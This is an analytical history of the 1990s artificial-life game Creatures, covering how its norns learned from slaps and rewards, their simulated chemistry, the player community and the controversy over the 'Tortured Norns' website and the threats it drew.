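# Cruelty to Norns and mourning for Tamagotchis: how players treated the virtual creatures of the 1990s

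## Virtual pets and the Creatures games in the 1990s

Creatures is a 1996 computer game in which the player raises norns, small furry animals that walk on two legs, learn words, breed, grow old and die. The company that made it, based in Cambridge, England, gave every norn simulated genes and body chemistry, and a small neural network that learned from reward and punishment. It told buyers that the animals were alive. Many players grew fond of their norns and were sad to lose them. At least one player enjoyed tormenting his norns and put up a website about it, and other players sent him hate mail because of the site. In the same years, children and adults grieved over Tamagotchis, egg-shaped plastic toys with a far simpler pet on a tiny screen.

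### Raising a norn

A game of Creatures began with a handful of eggs, and the developer, Millennium Interactive, said that no two copies of the game held the same ones. An early review, *Creatures, The Computer Game* (Möller, 1997), says that the player first picks eggs, whose sex is already visible, and places them in the landscape or in an incubator. Each egg hatched into a baby with big eyes and floppy ears. During its fifteen-minute babyhood, the player had to work out how to feed it, keep it from harm and start teaching it to speak.

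The player had no body in the game world. *Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996), the developers' technical report, explains that the mouse pointer turned into a human hand, which could move objects, wave to catch a norn's attention, and stroke or slap the norn. A stroke, or tickle, sent the norn a reward signal, and a slap sent a punishment signal. In *Nine hours to live in Eden*, a review of the first sequel, Sharples (1998) reports that a click on the nose tickled the norn and a click on the rear slapped it. Other reviewers complained that they kept hitting the wrong end and rewarding what they had meant to punish. The designers included slapping as half of the teaching method, so a conscientious player would have slapped a norn now and then.

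Players taught a norn a noun by typing it while the norn looked at the object, usually several times. A teaching machine in the norn's world showed pictures for verbs. A norn that had learned enough could follow a two-word order such as "push toy", or ignore it, and the player could then type "yes" or "no" instead of tickling or slapping it. Some plants nourished norns and others poisoned them. Grendels, a hostile green species, hit norns and gave them diseases. Adult norns mated with a long kissing sound and a pop, and the female later laid an egg with a mix of both parents' genes and occasional random errors. Norns took little care of their young, so the player had to look after them.

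A norn died after about nine hours of running time according to Sharples, or ten to fifteen according to the book chapter on virtual pets at DigitalSpace. Time stopped for the norns whenever the player closed the program, so these hours could be spread over weeks of evenings. Death was permanent, and the game included a graveyard where the player could put up a tombstone with a picture and an epitaph.

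Sharples, a professor of educational technology, had seen academic demonstrations of such systems and had read a technical paper on this one before he played. He still caught himself talking to the screen, felt an urgent responsibility for his first hatchling, and that night had his first dream about a computer program. This is one man's testimony in a lively review, but it suggests that knowing how a norn worked was not enough to prevent such feelings. The animals' obvious defects apparently did not prevent them either. Norns walked into walls so persistently that players had a word for it, "wallbonk".

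### Artificial life and virtual pets

Artificial life is the attempt to produce the properties of living things, such as metabolism, reproduction and evolution, in software or machines. Tierra, by the biologist Tom Ray, was a well-known example at the time. Its inhabitants were pieces of code that copied themselves until they filled the computer's memory, and then a routine named the Reaper killed off the oldest. *The Creatures are coming*, a preview published in The Independent before the game's release, compared Tierra with Creatures and judged the norns much more sophisticated.

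A virtual pet is a program or toy that presents a creature for its owner to look after. Tierrans were not virtual pets, because nobody was meant to feed or name them. A virtual pet needs no simulated biology, and a Tamagotchi was purely a pet. Creatures tried to combine the two, and Grand and colleagues called their animals "virtual pets" in the opening lines of a paper mostly about neurons and genes. Because either can exist without the other, it is possible to ask how much of people's attachment to norns came from the simulated biology and how much from looking after them.

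The main products arrived within about three years:

- **1995:** The American company PF.Magic releases Dogz, animated dogs that live on the computer's desktop. Catz follows in 1996, and the series becomes known as Petz.
- **November 1996:** The Japanese toy company Bandai releases the Tamagotchi in Japan, according to Wellcome Collection, the London museum and library.
- **November or December 1996:** Creatures goes on sale in Europe and Australia. Accounts differ on the month.
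- **May 1997:** Tamagotchis reach North American toy shops along with two rivals, Giga Pets and Nano pets. Retailers could not keep up with demand, according to Kidscreen's *Retailers predict a virtual petting zoo* (1997).
- **July 1997:** Creatures reaches North America, an event that GameSpot's *Mindscape Brings Creatures to the US* treated as the toy craze spreading to the PC. Japan got the game at about the same time, according to *The Creatures Global Digital Ecosystem* (1999).
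- **August and September 1998:** Creatures 2 comes out in North America and then in Britain.

PF.Magic called Dogz "the world's first virtual pet" in a paper at Game Developer. This marketing claim is debatable, since Grand and colleagues mention an earlier electronic aquarium, El-Fish, in which people designed and bred tropical fish. It is fair to say that Dogz and the Tamagotchi made the idea popular, and that buyers already knew what a virtual pet was when Creatures reached American shops.

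### Steve Grand and CyberLife

Steve Grand, who designed Creatures, left school with two A levels (the British school-leaving examinations) and taught himself biology. In 1992 he pitched a desktop pet with a brain, and soon afterwards a game about "little computer ewoks", after the furry aliens in Star Wars. He wanted players to care about the animals, and he thought this required them to seem alive in all sorts of situations. Scripting every situation in advance was hopeless, so he simulated the animals' parts, such as nerve cells, chemicals and genes, and let the behaviour emerge from these.

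Millennium asked Dave Cliff, an artificial-life researcher at the University of Sussex, to check whether Creatures could properly be called artificial life. Cliff told The Independent that he did not believe the company's description at first, but the norns' neural networks convinced him. He then joined the project as a consultant and co-wrote the technical report. His first assessment therefore has some value as an outsider's opinion, but he was working on the project by the time he gave his later ones.

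CyberLife began as Millennium's trade name for these techniques. By 1997 the developer was calling itself CyberLife Technology, and in 1998 Sony bought Millennium's conventional games business while the artificial-life team carried on separately. Grand left to do his own research, and the remaining company renamed itself Creature Labs. The series continued with Creatures 3 in 1999 and two simpler games for young children. In 2001 the company released Docking Station, a free online add-on that let norns travel between players' computers. Creature Labs closed in 2003, but players kept using the games. In 2018 a writer for Rock Paper Shotgun tried norns that players had modified to live on light, and within a few hours had accidentally bred an immortal race with tiny heads.

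### The players

Most of the sales figures come from the companies, or from journalists who probably got them from the companies. The American publisher, Mindscape, announced on 3 November 1997 that it had sold more than 100,000 copies in the United States since late July, in a press release preserved on MobyGames' *Creatures* page. Worldwide sales were close to 400,000 by February 1998. Times Higher Education's *The self-taught star* (1998) gave a figure of 600,000 that October. Other counts from 1998 are lower, at 450,000 to 500,000, so "about half a million" is a safer estimate than 600,000. One estimate put the norn population in mid-1998 at five million. That is ten norns for every copy sold, roughly the most that a home computer of the time could run, so five million is better treated as an upper limit.

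Sharples reported that more than 40 per cent of users were female, but did not say where the figure came from. He attributed it to the game being about nurturing, while most of its rivals were about killing aliens.

Players met mainly in alt.games.creatures, a newsgroup, or public discussion board, on the Usenet network. They also built websites and joined them into webrings, loops in which each site links to the next. Mindscape counted more than 150 independent sites in November 1997, and Sharples reported more than 400 eleven months later. By then CyberLife's own site was getting about 500,000 hits a week, though a single visitor produces many hits.

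Players could save a norn as a file and email it to someone else, and it would go on living and could breed in that person's copy of the game. Some sites ran "stud services" for strong and long-lived norns. Players also traded genomes, which they could edit with a kit sold by CyberLife, and made COBs, new objects such as toys and foods that anyone could add to the norns' world with a tool that came with the game. Fanlore, a wiki that fans write about their own communities, summarizes a 1997 *Wired* interview in which four early players spoke of the sadness of losing a first norn. One of them, Rob Sedgebeer, had crossed a norn with a grendel after CyberLife had declared this impossible. The breeds they listed included the "Highlander", which was almost immortal, and another that starved because it could not move.

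Some people were uncomfortable with this. The newsgroup had a subgroup called the Rights for Norns Society. Sharples, who had seen sites where players described hacking mutations into norn genomes, called Creatures "an experiment in the ethics of artificial life". He did not expect it to stay charming once a million adolescents could play parent and God.

These players also knew a great deal about norn biology, in some cases as much as the company did. Some of those who argued about whether a norn could suffer had read its genes line by line. In 1997 CyberLife hired a newsgroup member known as Slink to help design the genome for Creatures 2. She disagreed with the company's changes and quit two weeks before her contract ended. The genome that went on sale produced norns that could become infertile or fail to eat, and its genes for walking uphill and downhill were swapped. Slink published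 repairs one day before CyberLife did. The company then withdrew from the newsgroup and stopped mentioning it on its official sites.

### Alive, conscious, and able to be wronged

Makers and players freely called the virtual creatures "alive", and often meant more than that they were living things. It helps to distinguish being alive from being conscious, and both from being something that can be wronged.

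Researchers in artificial life judge whether a system is alive by what it does, such as using energy to maintain itself, reproducing and evolving. Grand used a broad definition. In a 2000 *New Scientist* remark quoted on Stanford University's *Creatures* page, he said that any self-reproducing or metabolic system could count. Norns were both, he said, "so I am happy to call them alive". One can dispute whether a simulated metabolism is a metabolism. Even if norns are alive by Grand's definition, that does not show whether they feel.

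A creature is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that creature. An oak is alive, but nearly everyone supposes it has no experiences. It may also be possible to build a conscious machine that isn't alive because it neither eats nor reproduces. Norns had a variable that their designers named "pain", and they tended to behave in ways that lowered it, but the name doesn't establish whether they felt any pain.

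A moral patient is a being that can be wronged for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, but kicking over a sandcastle wrongs at most the child who built it. Many philosophers hold that only beings with experiences can be moral patients, so for them the question is whether norns feel anything. Some environmental philosophers include everything that lives, and on their view Grand's claim would matter morally even if norns felt nothing.

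The publicity for Creatures blurred the distinction between simulated and real life. The box promised that the creatures would display real "feelings", including hunger and pain. The developers' brochure told players, "Because they are alive, you must teach them well". The biologist Richard Dawkins called norns "quasi-conscious little pets", a phrase that the journalist Mark Frauenfelder repeats in *Artificial Life*. The "quasi" makes it unclear what Dawkins was claiming.

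Players and commentators made similar mistakes. A writer for Serendip Studio offered the online campaigns against the mistreatment of norns as further "proof" that norns are alive. The campaigns are good evidence of what some players believed, or at least of what upset them, but they don't show that norns are alive. People can be upset on behalf of a thing with almost no inner workings, as Tamagotchi owners were.

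## What happens inside a norn when it is slapped

A norn had far more inner workings than a Tamagotchi, and its makers published most of them. Grand and colleagues wrote their technical report shortly before Creatures went on sale, in enough detail for a reader to follow a slap from the player's click to a changed number in the norn's brain. The report has some gaps, and the released game differs from it in small ways, but players who later took the game apart have filled in much of the rest.

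### The brain

A norn's brain is an artificial neural network, a collection of simple units ("neurons" or "cells") that each hold a number and pass signals to one another along connections of varying strength. The first norns had about 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections. Alan Zucconi, who made a short documentary about the AI of Creatures, puts the exact count at 952 neurons. The home computers of 1996 limited the size of these brains. Grand and colleagues calculated that a computer running ten norns had to process some 20,000 neurons and 100,000 connections every second, or about two updates a second for each brain, on top of running the rest of the game.

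The neurons fall into nine groups, or lobes, and four of these matter most when a norn learns from a slap.

The attention lobe selects one thing for the norn to look at. It has a cell for each category of object, such as food, toy, norn or the hand. A cell becomes more active when its object is in view, and more active still when the object makes a noise or a player types its name. The norn looks at the object with the most active cell and directs its next action at that object.

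The perception lobe gathers about 128 signals. They cover what the norn is looking at, any verb it has just heard, how hungry, tired or frightened it is, and particular events. One of the event cells stands for "I've been slapped", and its neighbours stand for being patted and for bumping into a wall. The program switches the slap cell on directly, without simulating skin or nerve endings. It switches on the "food" cell in much the same way when food is in the norn's line of sight, so the norn doesn't have to make out a shape.

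The concept lobe, the largest with 640 cells, recognises situations. Each cell takes a few signals from the perception lobe and fires only if all of them are active, so one cell might stand for "I am hungry, I am looking at food, and it is near me". The report gives a maximum of four signals per cell, but Zucconi and Creatures Wiki, a player-written reference site, give three for the first game. The wiring is random at birth. Useful connections last, while the others weaken until they detach and reattach elsewhere. Grand and colleagues needed a scheme like this because a separate cell for every possible combination of inputs would have required far more cells than the machine could handle.

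The decision lobe has sixteen cells, not all of them in use, for actions such as "push", "run" and "walk west". It has no cell for eating, because a norn eats by pushing food. According to Zucconi, each of these cells typically receives 128 excitatory connections from the concept lobe, which favour the action, and 128 inhibitory ones, which count against it. The program keeps a running total for every action:

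*new total = old total + excitatory signals − inhibitory signals*

The total also gradually returns towards a resting level, so old signals fade. The norn carries out the action with the highest total until another action's total exceeds it.

### The chemistry

A norn's bloodstream is a list of up to 256 numbered chemicals, each with a concentration. In Martha Brummet's list of the chemicals in the first two games, pain is chemical 1 and hunger is chemical 3. The numbers have no built-in properties, so chemical 1 is pain only because of the genes that refer to it.

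These genes come in three main kinds. Emitter genes release a chemical in response to a value in the brain or body. Receptor genes set a value in the brain or body according to how much of a chemical is present. Reaction genes turn chemicals into other chemicals at a given rate. One chain of reactions turns starch into glucose and then into energy, which gives the norn a crude metabolism.

The same machinery runs the drives. The first norns had thirteen: pain, need for pleasure, hunger, coldness, hotness, tiredness, sleepiness, loneliness, overcrowding, fear, boredom, anger and sex drive. Each drive has its own chemical, and the level of that chemical shows up as activity in a matching brain cell. Events in the world do not change a drive directly. They release a "raiser" or a "reducer", and Grand and colleagues give two reactions for what follows:

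*drive raiser → drive + punishment*

*drive reducer + drive → reward*

"Punishment" and "reward" are also chemicals, and norns learn from them. The second reaction needs some of the drive to be present, so food produces reward in a hungry norn but not in a full one, where the reducer has no hunger to react with. Norns therefore learn to eat when they are hungry and not when they are full, without anyone having written a rule for it.

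As a side effect of the first reaction, punishment rises when hunger does, and the norn learns to avoid whatever it was doing at the time. Some players thought this was a mistake. *gen 1 genetics overview males* (2011), a post on a norn breeder's blog, describes a family of norns with altered drive reactions so that they "don't get punished for silly things like getting hungry". The same norns had an extra gene that lowered their sex drive whenever the player slapped them, so the effect of a slap depended largely on the norn's genes.

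### The learning rule

The reward and punishment chemicals act on the whole decision lobe, and neither marks which connection led to the reward or punishment. A norn makes a new choice about every second, so the program needs a way to link the punishment to the choice that led to it.

Grand and colleagues handled this by giving every connection into the decision lobe a quantity they called susceptibility. It rises when the connection carries a signal to a firing cell, which means that the connection matches both the norn's current situation and its current action. It then decays exponentially, so a reward or punishment that arrives soon afterwards mostly affects the connections behind the latest choice, and one that arrives late affects them less.

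The report has no single equation for the change in a connection's weight, because the genes could specify many different ones. In simplified form, its description comes to this:

*change in excitatory weight = k × susceptibility × reward*

*change in inhibitory weight = k × susceptibility × punishment*

Here *k* is a constant that sets how fast the norn learns. Multiplying the terms is the simplest reading of the paper's description, but the actual genes may have been more complicated. The paper calls the mechanism Hebbian, after the idea that a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active together. In a norn, the weight also needs a reward or punishment chemical to change.

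In the report's scheme, punishment strengthens a separate set of connections that count against the action and leaves the excitatory connections unchanged. *Mucking About with Norn Brains* (2016), a blog post by a player who watched the process with brain-monitoring tools, explains it the same way. Zucconi writes that a bad outcome weakens the connections responsible for it, which is a fair summary of how the norn ends up behaving but differs from the mechanism in the report. A slapped norn therefore keeps the attraction to the action that it learned from reward, even as the slap strengthens the connections opposing it.

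Each connection also has two weights. Behaviour depends on the short-term weight, which changes sharply after a single reward or punishment. It then falls back towards the long-term weight, which rises slightly. The long-term weight acts as a moving average over many episodes. Grand and colleagues wanted a norn to avoid a bad choice straight away but not forever, since a situation "may not always be as bad as first experience suggests".

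### A slap in the middle of a meal

Suppose a hungry norn is eating a piece of cheese and the player slaps her. Neither the technical report nor the manual gives the dose of pain in a slap or the weights in a typical brain, so the numbers in this example are illustrative, but the order of events and the direction of each change come from the report.

Before the slap, the norn's attention is on the cheese, and three of her concept cells are firing. They stand for "hungry and looking at food", "hungry and looking at food that is near me" and "hungry and near the thing I am looking at". Each is connected to the "push" cell by an excitatory connection of weight 40 and an inhibitory one of weight 10. If all three cells fire with a strength of 1, "push" gets 3 × 40 − 3 × 10 = 90. Her next-best option, walking left, gets 60, so she pushes the cheese, which means she eats it.

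The cheese releases a hunger reducer, which reacts with the hunger in her blood and produces reward. The three excitatory weights go up from 40 to 50. If the player left her alone, she would be keener on food than before.

Then the player clicks on her rear. The "I've been slapped" cell switches on, and a pain raiser enters her blood and turns into pain and punishment. The connections from the three concept cells to "push" are still susceptible because she was eating a moment ago, so the punishment raises their inhibitory weights from 10 to 35. "Push" now gets 3 × 50 − 3 × 35 = 45, which is less than 60, so she leaves the cheese and walks left.

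This doesn't last. If the long-term weights have moved a fifth of the way towards the new values by the time the short-term weights settle, the total for "push" recovers to 81 and she eats again. Each further meal with a slap takes another 9 off the settled total, and after the fourth it stays below the total for walking away.

| Illustrative values | Each excitatory weight | Each inhibitory weight | Total for "push" | Total for "walk left" |
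|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meal | 40 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| Just after the slap | 50 | 35 | 45 | 60 |
| Once the short-term weights settle | 42 | 15 | 81 | 60 |
| After four such meals, settled | 48 | 30 | 54 | 60 |

Pain is a drive, so it feeds into the norn's perception lobe and can change what she does right away, through any concept cell that includes it. Punishment changes the weights, which affects what she does next time. According to Creatures Wiki, a blow from the hand causes both pain and punishment, while a blow from another creature causes pain. This is a little puzzling, since the report's general reaction produces punishment whenever a raiser increases a drive. Perhaps the released game added extra punishment to blows from the hand.

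Concept cells that include hunger fire more strongly as a norn gets hungrier, which can send her back to food she was slapped for eating. If all three signals became 50% stronger, the total just after the slap would rise from 45 to 67.5, and she would go back to the cheese. But if a player slapped her so often that the inhibitory weights outgrew the excitatory ones, the total would be negative. Stronger signals would then push it further below zero, and in theory she would avoid food more firmly the hungrier she got. Her genes partly protect her from this. Zucconi counts nineteen instincts in the first norns, one of which rewards eating when hungry, and the brain processes these during sleep.

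The norn also learns a broader lesson than the player intended, because she has no cell for this piece of cheese, or even for cheese in general. The first game had one category for food, so the lesson covered all food. According to the *Creatures 2* manual, norns "are only able to understand categories", and cheese and honey both belong to processed food. Carrots and potatoes had their own category in the second game, so a norn could learn to avoid cheese and still eat carrots.

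Norns also learn from irrelevant details. In *Mucking About with Norn Brains*, the player checked on a newly hatched norn that had been playing with a spinning top. Three concept cells had formed connections that encouraged her to push things. Two involved boredom, which the toy relieved. The third stood for being hungry near a toy. She happened to be hungry while she played, so the reward strengthened that connection too. This is only one norn, and the player partly inferred what each cell stood for, but the result is consistent with the learning rule. A slap would likewise lead a norn to associate the punishment with details that merely happened to be present.

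Timing matters too. If susceptibility halved every two seconds (again an illustrative figure), a slap four seconds late would have only a quarter of its full effect on the connections behind eating. If the norn had started walking by then, the slap would mostly discourage walking. The manual nevertheless advises players to slap a norn who ignores an order and then repeat the order. A norn has no cell for disobedience, so at best the slap would make her less likely to repeat whatever she did instead when she next heard that verb while looking at that object. To help players with aim, though not with timing, the second game drew a small red devil on the hand when it was in position to slap and an angel when it was in position to tickle.

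### Reward that would not go away

This rule depends heavily on the two chemicals clearing quickly, as the Creatures 2 genome shows. After about an hour of play, many norns in that game began walking into walls and seemed to forget how to eat and sleep, which players called One Hour Stupidity Syndrome.

Creatures Wiki credits the main diagnosis to Lis Morris, a player who worked on norn genetics. She found that the norns' own actions produced too much of the reward and punishment chemicals, which built up in the brain. Suppose a norn eats some cheese and gets a reward that is still there ten seconds later, when she walks into a wall. The connections behind walking into the wall are now the susceptible ones, so the reward strengthens them. If she then pushes a toy or stands still, it strengthens those connections too. As Morris put it, decisions "were being rewarded more or less randomly",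 so a norn in that state could not learn which of them had done her good.

Leftover punishment would have the same fault in reverse. A slap for hitting another norn would also discourage whatever the slapped norn did in the next few moments, including walking away peacefully. An owner who slapped and tickled at exactly the right times could therefore still have ended up with a confused norn that could starve next to food, even though nobody had mistreated it.

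Others blamed different parts of the brain. Chris Double thought the problem was attention. A norn could not choose what to look at according to her needs, so a bouncing ball or a talkative player could keep her from going to eat. A player known as LummoxJR thought the concept lobe was too small relative to the perception lobe. Each view led to a repaired genome, and according to the wiki all of the repairs worked. That does not settle who was right, because the repairs were not independent. Morris and Double combined their remedies in one breed, the Canny Norns, so its success doesn't show whether the chemical or the attentional explanation was correct. Double also helped LummoxJR, and a third repair, the Washu genome, borrowed from the Canny Norns. Morris's account best explains why the norns got worse with time, since chemicals accumulate, whereas an undersized lobe is present from birth.

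### What the design contains and lacks

The design includes a variable called pain. A slap raises it, it affects what the norn does while it is high, and norns learn to avoid actions that raise it. *Creatures 2* gave norns separate organs, and its manual lists seventeen drives and needs. The new ones were thirst, suffocation, stress and injury, which was distinct from pain. A machine in the game taught norns a word for each of the seventeen, so a norn that the player had just slapped could say it was in pain. The manual presents this as a norn telling its owner "how she actually feels". The machine linked a word to a drive, so the norn's statement is good evidence that the drive was high, but not of anything beyond that.

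Players could also easily change the link between slapping and pain. Creatures Wiki describes the Confused Norns, a breed that a player called Lady Marava made for the second game. A tickle raises their pain, and a slap lowers their need for pleasure. She also swapped their facial expressions, so they look shocked when they are content. The breed illustrates how little a norn's face or the player's intention reveals about its chemistry.

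A norn has no memory of particular events. Its concept lobe holds types of situation, such as being hungry near food, although Grand and colleagues write that it is where "event memories are laid down and evoked". Nothing records that a slap happened on a certain occasion, or before or after something else. Once the chemicals have cleared, a slap leaves only a set of slightly larger weights, and ten mild slaps could leave the same weights as a few hard ones. The third game did not change this. The player hello-robotto, who wrote a guide to the norn brain in that game, counts fifteen lobes, but the equivalent of the concept lobe is smaller, at 440 cells, and still combines at most three signals. A lobe that registers facts about the norn's own situation, such as that it is falling, is not connected to the rest of the brain.

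Norns do not plan either. For each action, the brain adds up the values that past rewards and punishments have attached to the present situation, then selects the action with the highest total. It does not work out what each action would lead to and compare the results. The closest thing to planning came from players. According to Creatures Wiki's *Canny Norn* page, Morris and Double added three lobes that let a norn identify a need, learn which object satisfied it, and go looking for that object. The makers went some way in the same direction in the third game, where signals about the norn's drives do reach the attention lobe, so hunger can influence what it looks at. This helps the norn choose a target better, but it still does not work out a sequence of steps.

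Learned fear of a neutral signal bears most directly on the players' later argument over whether a norn could be traumatised. If an experimenter repeatedly plays a tone to a rat just before giving it a shock, the rat comes to show fear at the tone alone. A norn in the first game could learn something that looks similar. If a player rang a bell and slapped her every time she ate, she could learn not to eat while the bell was ringing, provided that a concept cell had picked up the sound. But this learning changes only the connection between a situation and an action. The report describes no process by which the bell itself would come to raise her fear or pain. The chemistry might have allowed one, since emitter genes can attach to brain cells. Grand and colleagues mention the control of arousal as one such link they had left out, and said they would wait to see whether evolution found such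 links.

A player can type "no" instead of slapping a norn. The norn hatches without knowing the word, but the manual lists "no" among the words on the teaching machine, with punishing a creature as its fixed function. The norn learns which sound goes with that function. It doesn't need to hear "no" before slaps for the word to sting, unlike a dog that learns to fear a shout because its owner hits it afterwards.

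The designers of the third game tried to give norns lasting feelings about individuals. hello-robotto describes a "friends and foe" lobe with 36 cells, meant to hold a creature's positive or negative feelings about others it knows, and a single-cell lobe for its general mood. The "friends and foe" lobe does not work in the game as sold, apparently because some of its connections are wrong, so norns make neither friends nor enemies. If it had worked, a norn could have come to fear a particular grendel that kept hitting it. Players later repaired the lobe in a set of edited genomes by correcting the connections and adding a second, supporting lobe.

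## The Tortured Norns website and the reaction to it

Nearly every Creatures player probably slapped a norn at some point. One player, Lis Morris, designed a breed called the Boney Grendels to run away from anyone who spanked them. According to Creatures Wiki, some players thought discipline and torture differed only in degree. The dispute began when people started saying publicly that they hurt their norns for fun.

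The fullest account from the time is Mark Frauenfelder's *The Norn Torturer*, a slightly edited reprint of an interview he first published on Wired's website as "Virtual Sadism". Most other accounts come from players who wrote years later, and some of them relied on the interview.

### AntiNorn and his site

The first boast came from someone calling himself "NornAbuse", who wrote in alt.games.creatures that he loved to beat his norns for no reason. A player called AntiNorn read the post as an obvious "troll", meant to provoke angry replies, and it did provoke them. NornAbuse may never have hurt a norn, and Creatures Wiki calls him only a "supposed" torturer.

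AntiNorn wanted to see how players would respond to actual abuse of norns. He put up a site called Tortured Norns, with pictures of norns he had abused and downloadable copies of the creatures, and announced it in the newsgroup. He used GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages for free, because he meant to take the site down after a few days. He told Frauenfelder that he changed his mind because the response was so large.

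By then AntiNorn was beating norns from the minute they hatched, starving them and handing them to grendels. According to Creatures Wiki, he later added more norns, COBs for torturing them, and recipes like "Breaded Hatchling Norn". A few other sites followed, including Melantha Bacchae's milder Feral Farms, but none attracted as much attention.

Tortured Norns had much the same contents as an ordinary fan site. Birgit Richard's *Norn Attacks and Marine Doom*, an essay on death in virtual worlds from about the same time, describes how fond players named their norns, kept pictures of them in a virtual family album and arranged their funerals. Breeders also shared norns and COBs. AntiNorn offered pictures, norns and COBs too, but the norns on the site had been beaten.

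Richard counts neglect as "psychic violence", because a norn whose owner ignored it or raised it badly could waste away and die. By that standard, many bored or confused players mistreated their norns, though nobody sent them hate mail. AntiNorn differed from these players by mistreating norns deliberately and inviting people to look.

### Why he did it

AntiNorn gave Frauenfelder several reasons besides curiosity about the reaction. He was bored with the other Creatures sites, 95 per cent of which, by his estimate, were "cutesy" pages of norn romance stories and COBs that cured everything. He thought players had exhausted the loving and nurturing side of the game. He wanted to give bored breeders a challenge, and he found it fascinating to be the bad guy. When asked, he said he really did enjoy torturing norns, but he also enjoyed breeding, teaching, observing and even rehabilitating them.

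He was probably first motivated by curiosity about the reaction, since that is the only one of these reasons that fits a site meant to last a few days. The challenge to breeders sounds more like a reason for keeping the site going. Fanlore makes this motive sound more charitable than it was, summarising him as saying that he wanted to help people learn to rehabilitate abused animals. In the interview he claimed only that some players had learned genetics and COB-making to treat his norns, and that he had enjoyed talking to them. He does seem to have cared about the craft, since at least one of his norns had a genetic disorder as well as poison in her blood, and the pictures alone would have been enough to annoy people.

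Frauenfelder called the site an experiment on the Creatures community and asked AntiNorn what he had learned from it. AntiNorn answered that the majority of supposedly loving players were "vindictive, hateful people who lack a firm grip on reality". His evidence doesn't support this, because he heard from people angry enough to write to him and had no way of counting the players who didn't care about the site or never saw it.

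The experiment also had a more basic flaw, which is that AntiNorn hurt norns and taunted the people who loved them at the same time, so it is hard to tell which made people angry. Many years later, a player called SplurgyA posted a history of the affair on a Reddit forum about disputes within hobbies. A commenter called Feshtof argued that AntiNorn had gone to a place where people plainly cared about these creatures, set out to upset them, and carried on once he saw that it worked. On this view, his victims were the players. This must be part of the explanation, but some people spent hours nursing his norns back to health, which would be an odd way to respond to a personal insult.

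### Who he was, and when this happened

AntiNorn described himself to Frauenfelder as a man in his late twenties, serving in the US Navy and addicted to the internet. Nobody else in the surviving accounts confirms any of this. One reader of SplurgyA's history calls him "the Naval Officer", though he never claimed to be an officer.

The reprint of the interview is headed "6 December 30, 1998", which is garbled. December 1998 cannot be right, because AntiNorn said he expected no major changes to his site until Creatures 2 came out, and that game had been on sale in North America since August 1998. Frauenfelder also mentions that he had written about norn breeders "a couple of weeks ago", very likely meaning his interview with four early players, which Fanlore dates to 1997. Fanlore dates "Virtual Sadism" to 1998, citing an archived copy of the original page. If both dates are right and the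 articles appeared only weeks apart, the interview came out in the first weeks of January 1998, and the site probably went up in late 1997.

AntiNorn's statement that he had been playing for a little over a year fits this less well, because Creatures did not reach American shops until July 1997. To have played that long, he would have needed a copy from Europe or Australia, where the game went on sale at the end of 1996. As a sailor, he could easily have bought one abroad, or he may have been careless about the length of time. Either explanation is easier to believe than an interview in December 1998 about a sequel that was already on sale.

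### Slave

The first norn that AntiNorn offered for download was a female called Slave. He had taught her to call the hand "God". According to Creatures Wiki, she arrived in a new owner's game with a high level of the poison glycotoxin in her blood and a genetic alcohol problem. In his description of her, which the wiki reproduces, AntiNorn wrote that grendels had abused her and that he had beaten her senseless.

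Besides Slave's genome, the file that a player downloaded therefore held her blood chemistry, her vocabulary, and presumably whatever her brain had learned from the beatings. A breeder who wanted to help her had to deal with each of these separately.

The poison was the urgent problem. The only treatment was to inject Slave with a large amount of glycogen, the body's reserve of sugar, and keep checking her level. This suggests that the toxin destroyed glycogen. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of toxin used up one unit of glycogen, and that Slave arrived with 100 units of toxin and 60 of glycogen. Her whole reserve would disappear and 40 units of toxin would remain. If the breeder then injected 80 units of glycogen, the remaining toxin would be used up and she would have 40 units of glycogen left. A dose too small to use up the toxin would only have delayed the loss of her reserve.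 She would also have been burning glycogen to stay alive, which is why the breeder had to keep checking.

The effects of the beatings would have taken longer to undo. Tickling could not erase what she had learned from the slaps, but a patient owner could outweigh it by rewarding her for eating and other sensible behaviour.

Breeders could not cure Slave's alcohol problem this way, because it came from her genes. SplurgyA writes that AntiNorn had altered her so that her body constantly produced alcohol. If a single gene was responsible, she would have passed it on to roughly half of her offspring by a healthy mate. According to SplurgyA, breeders cleared out the poison, mated her with their best norns, and discovered the gene only when her drunken descendants started staggering, passing out and dying. Some breeders had kept no backups of their pedigree lines.

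AntiNorn told a similar story with relish in the description on Creatures Wiki. He claims that nearly every norn lover had imported Slave and unwittingly bred drunken children from her, so that the rescuers had themselves "basically tortured generations of newborns". He was boasting, and couldn't have known what happened in other people's games. The trick would certainly have worked on an incautious breeder, but there is no good evidence of how many people fell for it. The clearest personal memory comes from lializzy, a reader of SplurgyA's history, who was a child when Slave was available and did not know enough to treat her.

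Frauenfelder reports that several people downloaded AntiNorn's norns, restored them to "health and happiness" and offered the recovered animals on their own sites. AntiNorn welcomed this response, since he had wanted to challenge breeders with norns that needed expert care.

It is less clear what the rescues achieved for the norns. AntiNorn's original site included a recording of him slapping Slave to death, yet anyone could still download her alive. Each download produced another copy of her in the same condition, and curing one copy did not change the file on AntiNorn's site. While a norn was stored as a file, nothing happened in her brain or blood. Someone who believed that norns really suffered should perhaps have left Slave there, since importing her restarted the poison's effects. The rescuers apparently did not see it this way, and may have thought of Slave as a single animal in somebody's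 custody, like a dog in a bad home.

### The threats

AntiNorn began receiving threats by email almost as soon as he announced the site. In one that Frauenfelder prints, the sender promises to chain AntiNorn to a wall and beat him bloody, let friends beat him further, inject him with painful chemicals, starve him almost to death, and then turn him loose. The sender gives the reason at the end: "Then you'll perhaps know how the little innocent defenseless norns feel".

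Frauenfelder introduces this message as a death threat, but the writer seems to want AntiNorn alive. The punishments closely follow what AntiNorn did to norns. He beat them, let grendels attack them, put toxins in their blood, starved them, and released them into other people's worlds. The writer had evidently looked at the site fairly carefully, and wanted AntiNorn to feel what he had inflicted. This wish makes sense as retribution only if the norns felt something too, or if the writer was angry enough to talk as though they did.

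It is hard to say how many such messages there were. According to Creatures Wiki, AntiNorn reported death threats on several occasions and claimed that many of the emails were unprintable, even on his own site. Both claims come from AntiNorn himself. Creatures Wiki also states that many players did no more than express their disgust in public.

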